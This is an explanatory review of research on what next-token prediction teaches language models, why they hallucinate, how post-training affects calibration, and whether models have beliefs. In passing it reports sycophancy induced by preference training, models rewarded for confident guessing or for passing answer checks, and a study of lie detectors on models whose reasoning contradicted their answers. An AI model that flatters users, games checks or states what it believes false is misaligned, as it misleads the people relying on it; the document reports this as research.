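The model was worse at distinguishing different boards when they had the same legal next moves, scoring 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on others. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. The networks had apparently learned to group boards by their legal next moves. Rofin and colleagues point out that direct learning rewards this.

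However, pretraining helped a lot in another test by Vafa and colleagues. They trained networks to predict whether the board had more black or white discs, which depends on every disc, not only those that affect the next move. The pretrained network was correct 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without pretraining. So pretraining taught the network about the whole board, but the network doesn't reliably use that knowledge when it has only 100 randomly labeled examples. The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of positions, since all the sequences were parts of 210 ten-move openings that led to the same board.

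### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with orbits came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Each interval on a coordinate axis had its own token, and the tokens for neighbouring intervals were unrelated at the start of training, so a network had to learn that interval 3,001 lies next to interval 3,002. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa and colleagues had released hadn't learned this well. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four loose clusters. The force in Newton's law depends on distance, so a network that represents positions this poorly would struggle to compute the force.

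Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and replaced the usual loss with the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. Vafa and colleagues had tried something similar and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors, which grew as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to earlier positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors, and it then predicted better than the version with tokens.

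These changes made the network more accurate, but it still didn't compute forces precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues had to limit how many earlier positions it could use. If the time between positions is short, Newtonian mechanics gives approximately

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + (time step)² × acceleration

Without any force, a planet would repeat its last movement. Its two latest positions therefore provide everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that has only those two positions must work out the effect of the force. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

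Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of information:

| Positions available to the network | R² for the force | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. In this experiment, the network closest to Newton's physics was therefore the worse predictor. An ellipse is a real property of an orbit, so the network with 100 positions had learned something true about the planets that was more useful for its task than the force.

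The reply shows that Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't reveal a general limit of prediction, but it doesn't fully answer them. In Liu and colleagues' data, every sun pulled equally strongly, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the mass of the sun varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strong the pull was. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which can find information that a network doesn't use, and didn't repeat the test in which a network has to learn forces from a few examples. And they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

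### When the training text gives away the intermediate steps

Sometimes training doesn't even produce an accurate predictor. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a simple task where this happens. Five roads lead out of a village and never meet again. A prompt lists every stretch of road in random order, then names the village and a destination at the end of one road. The network has to list the stops from the village to the destination. The easy solution is to start at the destination and trace the road backwards.

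Networks similar to GPT-2, including a large pretrained version, learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new maps with the same layout, they did no better than picking a road at random, which would be right 20% of the time with five roads. Mamba, a different type of network, also failed.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to the way next-word training presents the answer. When the network has to predict the third stop, its context already contains the correct second stop, so it only has to find the stretch of road that starts there. Every stop after the first is easy to predict this way, and only the first requires the network to find the right road. The whole procedure is hard to learn from that single token, because a network that traced most of the road back correctly but made one mistake would do no better than chance. To confirm the explanation, they gave trained networks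 a first stop on a randomly chosen road. The networks nearly always followed that road to its end, whether or not it led to the destination.

Finding the right road would reduce the loss on the first stop by log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but gradient descent can't learn to do this, much as it couldn't be expected to learn factoring. When the answers were reversed to begin with the destination, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. Training networks to predict the whole road without seeing earlier stops also worked on some of the easier maps. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who ran these experiments, suspect that stories pose a similar problem, since an author may plan the ending before writing the beginning, but they haven't tested this.

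Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found a related failure with rules that connect facts. They created artificial worlds with 1,024 places and actions such as "left" and "right", which undo each other, so if "left" leads from place 2 to place 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained networks on two-step paths that named every place along the way, but left out some moves that could be inferred from the others. The networks learned all the moves they saw but almost none of the missing ones. Larger networks and longer training didn't help.

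When the input left out the places in between, so that the networks had to keep track of where they were, they got an average of 96% of the missing moves right across three kinds of rule. One of these rules was that going forward and then right leads to the same place as going right and then forward. The networks never learned that repeating some action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. They also struggled with chains of inferences. In one world, they got 95% of moves right that followed directly from moves in the training data, but only 49% when they first had to infer another missing move, and 15% when the chain was one step longer.

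This may help explain why Othello-GPT did so well. Game transcripts list the moves but leave out the boards, so a network has to work out the board. A list of planetary positions leaves out much less. If this is right, prediction teaches a network most about a process when the text includes the effects but omits the steps that connect them. Ordinary text often does this. A novelist who has mentioned that a character left the room doesn't repeat it in every later sentence, but it still affects who can speak next.

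### How much of this applies to ordinary text

A model can predict data accurately without learning the parts of the underlying process that don't affect that data. For example, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give different predictions for a spacecraft that fires its engine, but the training data included no such spacecraft, so training didn't reward the network for learning Newton's law rather than Kepler's ellipses. More examples of the same orbits could not have changed this. In Othello, the colour of almost any disc can affect a later move, so much more of the process is reflected in the data.

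Text reveals more about gravity than a list of orbits does, because it describes satellites, tides and falling objects, which all follow the same law, and it also states the law outright. A model trained on textbooks doesn't have to rediscover gravity from planets, so the failure of the orbit network doesn't show that a text model lacks Newton's law. But a model that knows the law may still fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, even though multiplying the force on a planet by its squared distance from the sun always gives the same number. The test covered only five solar systems and labelled the forces only as "outcomes", so the models first had to recognise what they were predicting. Newer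 models may well do better.

In other ways, text is a harder case. Almost every move in Othello depends on the board, and Othello-GPT used all its parameters to learn a single game. In ordinary text, any one fact affects only a tiny share of the words, and a model has to learn about millions of things. Li and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to natural language.

Some direct evidence from text comes from Rofin and colleagues, who trained small networks on simple children's stories and blocked some of them from pre-caching, or preparing information for later words. This raised the loss per token from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching clearly mattered. But probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, worked about equally well in both groups. Basic grammar therefore seems learnable without pre-caching, while something else in the stories requires it. In Gemma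 2, a language model from Google, they found that features with an unusually large effect on later words, relative to the next word, often had to do with programming or the formal structure of a text. The same was often true of features with an unusually small effect on later words, so the pattern is hard to interpret. Neither experiment shows that the networks represented the events a text describes.

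Detkov and Thomson also took pretrained language models of up to four billion parameters and trained them further on facts about 512 people from Wikidata, whose names they had replaced. When the sentences named everyone involved, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models got only about 1% of the missing facts right, on average, for two kinds of rule. When the sentences took the form "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models named 73% of the missing grandparents correctly and got 45% right for pairs such as predecessor and successor. But the models didn't learn from either wording to infer that Dana is Ines's child, a failure much like the reversal curse.

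The 73% probably overstates how much the models inferred, because a sentence about a parent's parent nearly answers a question about a grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed such shortcuts from one of their artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. The sentences also followed fixed templates, whereas web text states facts in many ways, and that variety helped networks retrieve facts in the experiments with biographies.

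The experiments on games and orbits also don't address false training data, such as documents that name Sydney as Australia's capital. Every transcript in the random Othello data recorded a legal game, and every recorded position was where the simulated planet had been.

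## Why trained models still state falsehoods, and how later training changes the incentive

Even if every training document were as accurate as those records of games and orbits, a language model would still write plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) trace some of these to good prediction itself. They give the example of a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that next. But if a program makes up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all will be false.

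### A birthday nobody wrote down

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday and contains no clues to it. Ignoring leap years, the model's best prediction is to give each date a probability of 1/365, which means a loss of about 8.5 bits when a date appears. Favouring "I don't know" would make its predictions worse, because people who write down a birthday usually know it. Giving "I don't know" a probability of 90% would add 3.3 bits to the loss on every date. But if software uses the 1/365 probabilities to choose the next words, it will write a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

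The even spread is also a warning that the model has no information about the date. A reader who sees only the date the software picked doesn't get this warning.

### Judging whether a sentence is valid

Kalai and colleagues generalise the argument by comparing writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of true sentences from the same source as the training text, and half consists of falsehoods picked at random. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test if we count a sentence as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. For error-free training text, they prove that

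rate of false sentences ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid sentences. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to sentences above the threshold and how often those sentences occur in the text.

Half of the test is true and half is false, so twice the overall error rate equals the sum of the error rates on the two halves. The error rate on falsehoods is the share of them above the threshold. Each of these has a probability of more than 1/E, so the model must write falsehoods from this group at least as often as that share. The error rate on true text is the share of it below the threshold. A calibrated model gives sentences below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the text. The true sentences among them have a combined probability of at most V/E, so the rest of that total goes to falsehoods.

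The unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so all of them are classified as invalid. This misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the true error rate of 364/365.

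Training tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of all the sentences above the threshold up or down together, which gradient descent can easily learn to do. An optimal predictor would make no errors on such text because it would give every falsehood zero probability, but to do that it would need to know birthdays that no training document mentions.

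Models also misjudge some sentences that more capable models get right. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. R1, a model from the same company that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning can't supply missing facts, however, such as a birthday that was never recorded.

### Facts that occur once

To estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a person's birthday is stated only once in the training text, that statement would be new to a model trained on the rest. The share of birthday statements that appear exactly once therefore estimates what share of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new.

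If that share is 20%, a calibrated model should give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it hasn't seen. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models, which have only been pretrained, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound would hold even if a model had memorised every birthday it saw once, because the model would still make errors about people it never read about.

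The exact guarantee is weaker with fewer training examples, because the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of examples. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20% share, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples but gives no guarantee with 10,000.

The argument also leaves many hallucinations unexplained. Book titles usually appear in many documents, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make up titles, although models were notorious for it. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic either, where a model can learn a rule that determines the answer.

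### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. Their most important assumption is that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. They allow some departure from this, but the bound weakens as unseen facts become more predictable. Real text often breaks this assumption. A remark that someone is a Capricorn narrows their birthday to about a month, and the distances to City 50337 were enough for a model to infer that it was Paris. The theorem therefore limits how accurate a model can be about facts that nobody could infer from the text, but it isn't evidence that models can't infer other facts.

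Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework does not define truth apart from the text. It treats as fact any statement that the source of the documents can produce. If that source is Wikipedia, a statement that never occurs there counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

They also show that, under the same assumptions, almost all the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. To avoid hallucinating, it would have to repeat only what it had read. They derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the share of unseen facts. This bound needs fewer assumptions than Kalai and Vempala's best one, but it is very weak because it divides that share by the largest possible number of facts plus one. With a million facts and a share of 20%, it guarantees only that the rate is at least 0.00002%.

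*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) objects to a different argument, that the theory of computation makes hallucinations inevitable. It proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm could make them negligibly rare, but leaves open whether anyone could assemble that data. This is compatible with the birthday argument, because a sufficiently complete training text would include every birthday. Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly.

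Miao and Kearns (2025) reported the first experimental test of the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records that the models produced rose from about 0% to 50%. This rise fits the theory, but its size varied with the type of model and data. They also repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make models overconfident about familiar facts, which reduced hallucinations by up to 40%. The bound allows this reduction because the models became less well calibrated.

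### What later training rewards

Post-training can make a model avoid text that it would otherwise predict. In an example from the online essay *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, ChatGPT might predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word but give a different punchline because of its post-training. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 had no such training.

When a model is trained on people's choices between answers, training reinforces whatever those people approve of. They often approve of true answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which this training reduced common misconceptions. But if the person judging believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, training will reinforce "Sydney". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that this training can also increase sycophancy, where a model's confidence follows the user's opinion instead of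 the model's chance of being right.

When a program checks the answers, for example by running tests on code, training reinforces the ones that pass. This rewards correctness more directly, but only where a developer can write a reliable check. A program that checks only the final number in a solution also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

The tests that developers use to compare models matter too, because developers want high scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. On a test without it, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy.

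They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday loses about nine points on average.

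The mathematics of guessing is simple, but it is uncertain how much these tests contribute to hallucination in practice. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI claimed in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its announcement of the paper, that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations. If so, developers can reduce them even while most tests still reward guessing.

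### Confidence before and after

Rewarding correct answers can damage calibration even if the rewards contain no mistakes. Suppose that on a set of questions, a model gives its first choice a probability of 70% and its second choice 30%, and each turns out to be right that often. Prediction training has no reason to change these probabilities. Now suppose that a correct answer earns one point, and the model gives its first choice with probability q. The expected reward is

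0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

which is highest when q is 1. The reward therefore favours giving the first choice every time. If software picks answers at random according to the model's probabilities, accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. Its confidence is now 100%, which is 30 points too high.

In charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after post-training. Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which applies to everything a model might write.

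Later researchers have found the same pattern in other models. They usually report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. These are four of the seven models:

| Model | Accuracy before post-training | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
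|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

After post-training, the larger Gemma model got fewer than half of the questions right. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96%. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since the smallest model did little better than guessing before post-training but had a calibration error of only 0.07.

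*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found smaller changes across six pairs of models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Presenting the questions in chat format brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8 points.

The results extend beyond multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were mostly calibrated about the meaning of their answers, whatever the exact words, but that post-training could break this calibration. Pretrained models also lost it when they reasoned before answering maths questions, because they became underconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question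 was worded.

### Knowledge added or brought out

In the example with two choices, rewards improved accuracy without adding knowledge. Researchers disagree about how far this is true of training on automatically checked answers in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models from several families with versions trained this way, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but their advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with many attempts the base models could solve more problems. The paper concludes that the trained models' ways of reasoning were already in the base models.

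A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 1% to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, but its score for 256 attempts can rise by only eight points. However, more attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. Someone guessing a birthday at random 256 times would be right at least once about half the time. The correct reasoning reported in the base models is therefore stronger evidence than the scores alone.

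By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that improved the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, both with one attempt per problem and with 256. The method first has a model attempt problems repeatedly to find those at or beyond the limit of what it can solve. It then provides guidance from a teacher on those problems and uses rewards to reinforce the new ways of reasoning.

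This shows that post-training can extend what a model can do, but the new reasoning came at least partly from the teacher, so the two results are compatible. Rewarding a model's own attempts may mostly make its existing abilities more reliable, while guidance can add new ones.

Both experiments concern reasoning, and isolated facts may be different. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correctly naming a birthday it has never read. About one guess in 365 would be right, and rewarding those guesses could, in principle, eventually teach the model the date. But the developer must already know the date to check the guesses, and training the model on a document that states the date would provide the same information without any guessing.

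### Which results come from prediction alone

The accuracy of a current assistant therefore doesn't by itself show what next-word prediction rewards. A correct answer may depend on knowledge from pretraining, on later training that made the model use this knowledge more reliably, or on something later training added. The assistant may also have searched for the answer. A confident wrong answer may likewise come from a gap in the training text or from rewards for guessing.

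Evidence about prediction alone has to come from models that have only been pretrained, such as BERT, BLOOM, the versions of Llama 2 that researchers probed for coordinates, and the versions of OLMo 3 saved during pretraining. The small networks trained from scratch on biographies, maths problems and Othello games provide even cleaner evidence, because researchers controlled all their training text.

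GPT-4's results on ciphers and celebrities' parents and GPT-3.5's identification of City 50337 are less direct evidence because both models had been through post-training. The Alice and Bob experiments fall in between because they used pretrained models with some further training.

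## What it would take for a model's sentence to express a belief

A model without post-training will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as fluently as an astronomy textbook. If GPT-2 is given several pages arguing that ships only seem to sink below the horizon, followed by the words "The earth is", it might give "flat" a probability of 95% and "round" 2%. Software that picks words according to these probabilities will usually write "flat", but about once in 50 times it will write "round". Given the textbook instead, the same network with the same parameters would favour "round". Producing a sentence is therefore different from giving it a high probability, and neither shows that the model believes the sentence.

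Another reason probability is a poor measure of belief is that it depends on a sentence's length. If each of the 20 tokens in a true sentence has a probability of 1/2, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million, so a short false sentence can easily be more probable.

For a sentence to express a belief, the belief must also help produce it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding to say something that "does or does not mirror what you believe". A network could in principle believe that the earth is round and still write that it is flat. The paper adds that even if chatbots produce only "quasi-assertions", it doesn't follow that people learn from them in a fundamentally different way than from each other.

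### Two accounts of belief

On one account, a belief is an internal state that carries information about the world and guides behaviour. When someone believes that it is raining, something in their brain depends on the rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, makes them take an umbrella. In a language model, this internal state would have to consist of activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, borrow three conditions for such a state from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about whether a sentence is true, the network must use them for its task, and it must be possible for them to be wrong.

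On the other account, interpretationism, whether a system has beliefs depends on its behavior, not its internal workings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's version, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. To apply this to a model, researchers could ask it about the same fact in many ways, including by offering it bets, and check whether one set of beliefs predicts all the answers.

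The two accounts can conflict, as they do for an imaginary table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. We could predict the table's replies very well by treating it as a rational speaker, so on the second account it would have beliefs. But no state inside it tracks whether Paris is in France, so on the first account it would lack that belief.

On the second account, we can more easily credit a model with beliefs about text than with beliefs about the world. If we assume that GPT-2 aims to continue documents accurately, we can predict that it will write "flat" by supposing that it believes the author is a flat-earther, without supposing anything about its view of the earth. Assuming that it believes the earth is round is useful only if that helps us predict other outputs, such as the next entry in the log of a captain who keeps sailing west.

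*Are language models rational?* (2024) complicates the first account by pointing out that not every internal representation is a belief, even in people. Someone who imagines rain represents rain but makes no mistake if the day is dry. According to the paper, beliefs differ from other representations in having a distinct standard of correctness. Prediction training applies a different standard, under which a 70% probability for "Sydney" can be exactly right. The state behind that probability would count as a mistaken belief about Australia only if it had some further role in the network that made "Sydney" an error.

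Some researchers define belief less strictly. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses "belief" in a sense it calls "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)", in which even a raccoon has beliefs. It notes that many stricter definitions would exclude beliefs that people hold.

### Checking whether Burundi is south of Rwanda

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model has no beliefs. He imagines a woman who asks her partner which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks a chatbot. Both answer Burundi. The partner could check his answer by looking at a map or asking someone who knows the region, and he could change his mind if he was wrong. The chatbot is a language model plus software that gives the model the start of a conversation between a user and a clever AI. The model only predicts how the conversation continues.

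Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world. A language model on its own can't do this, no matter how often its sentences are true, because it has nothing outside itself to compare its words with. He accepts that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

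Shanahan also compares three completions. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and follows "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel, and the third a line from a rhyme. Shanahan argues that the model does the same thing in all three cases, which is to produce likely words. The task is the same, but a network may still process the three differently. Distinguishing real people from fictional ones would help it predict an encyclopedia, because their entries continue in different ways.

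His conclusion covers the bare model. He thinks connecting it to Wikipedia or a camera would make talk of belief more reasonable, though he is cautious about both. For example, a model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the kennel in the background.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and never meant to say that models cannot have beliefs because they are "just" predictors. In his view, the word originally belongs to situations such as checking whether a pot is full of water and acting on what one finds. He thinks the need for caution in using it gradually lessens as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and, eventually, robot bodies. He still finds it misleading to speak of a bare model's beliefs, because the model is completely passive.

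People also get much of their evidence by reading, which is a difficulty for Shanahan. Someone who looks up Burundi in Wikipedia sees only text. Shanahan replies that reading the page changes more in that person than a model of which words follow which, because people live in a world they share with other speakers. That is true of people, but he also assumes that a network reading the same page updates only its model of word sequences, which is the point in dispute.

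### An investor who cares only about money

Levinstein and Herrmann object to one step in Shanahan's argument, his claim that a model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences it predicts. They reply that we can't infer how a system works from the goal of its training. An investor who cares only about her returns still needs beliefs about companies to make money. In decision theory, an agent wants only to maximise utility, but to do so it has to estimate how likely various outcomes are. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict the next token.

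Othello-GPT supports them on this point, since it learned to represent and use the board just by predicting moves.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs. They consider the question largely empirical because the work on evolution they cite describes conditions in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, or in which an organism does better not to learn from its surroundings at all. Whether accurate beliefs help a model seems to depend on the text. Knowing the facts helps it predict scientific results, but often doesn't help it predict the posts of people who are mistaken.

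They also leave part of Shanahan's argument unanswered. The investor can read a company's accounts and see her losses, so she has the contact with the world that Shanahan finds missing in a bare model. Training corrects a model after every token, but the corrections come from text. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, and a bare model can take in new evidence only through its prompt. As Shanahan says, whether this is too little contact for belief depends partly on how we use the word "belief".

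### A truth probe that fails on "not"

An empirical question needs a measurement. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had devised the first kind, a small network that reads the activations at the end of a sentence and outputs a probability that the sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on labeled statements about six subjects and tested them on a seventh. They then tested them on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50%. The ranges cover three layers of the network:

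| Subject of the test | Accuracy on original statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Accuracy on negated statements after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would score roughly 17–19% on the negated facts, because it would be right only on those whose original versions it had got wrong. These probes did better than that, but still worse than guessing. Accuracy remained poor even after the extra training, which included the original version of every test statement and negated statements about the other subject.

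The second kind of probe, from Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses pairs of sentences that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives them probabilities p and q, its training lowers

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from answering 50% to both. Levinstein and Herrmann got the sum of these terms close to zero, but their probes were only 50–57% accurate. The last-layer probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. A probe that gives 0.97 to the sentence without a negation and 0.03 to the negated one in every pair gets a sum of about 0.001, which is almost perfect, without distinguishing true from false.

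Better training examples could fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a harder one would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of these are also widely believed. A probe could therefore learn to detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". Requiring consistency doesn't rule this out, because the probabilities that a claim is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

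These results count against the two probing methods more than against the idea that LLaMA has beliefs. Probes can miss a representation that exists, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose written reasoning revealed beliefs that contradicted their answers. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

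### Four criteria for "Paris is in France"

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for deciding when a probe has found something like a belief. They look inside the network because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs work badly for models. An economist can learn which of two events someone thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they pick happens. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can read and edit every number in its network.

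The first criterion is accuracy, which means that a probe should give high values to true statements and low values to false ones wherever we would expect the model to know the answer. If a probe rates "Paris is in France" as 95% likely to be true, that result alone doesn't establish accuracy, because a probe that always output 95% would give the same result. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well.

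The second criterion is coherence. If "Paris is in France" gets a probability of 95%, "Paris is not in France" should get about 5%. "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should get no more than 95%, and swapping its two halves should not change its probability. The probes that failed on negation do not meet this criterion.

Uniformity, the third criterion, means that the same way of reading the activations should work across subjects. A probe that works on statements about Paris should also work on "Seven is larger than two". Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in the activations that separated true from false statements about cities could change when the statements contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because if a network tracked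 truth differently for each subject, as it might, researchers would struggle to find out what it believed about anything new.

The last criterion, use, requires the network to rely on the representation to produce its output. If researchers edited the activations to mark "Paris is in France" as false, the model should become less likely to recommend Paris to someone who wants to visit France, but its answer about the height of the Eiffel Tower should stay the same. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper explains why accuracy can't replace this test. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make accurate forecasts by reversing his advice. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe may calculate the truth from activations that the network uses for something else.

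Use is also the hardest criterion to check, because how a model uses a belief depends on its task. True beliefs would help a model both to inform and to deceive, but in opposite ways. For example, a model writing as someone who denies that Paris is in France might use that fact only to work out what the person would deny.

A representation can meet each criterion in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets the criteria well. If so, they think it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs. The criteria are better suited to finding true beliefs than false ones. If a network stored Sydney as Australia's capital and relied on that in everything it wrote, a probe that correctly reported this would score lower on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein plan to start with facts that models should know and look for systematic mistakes only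 once a method works on those.

### Whose belief it would be

Even if a probe met all four criteria, it might not be clear what held the belief. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates from earlier work: the underlying model, a single instance of it with a particular text in its context, and the model while it plays a particular persona. The author portrayed in the flat-earth pamphlet clearly believes that the earth is flat, whether or not GPT-2 does.

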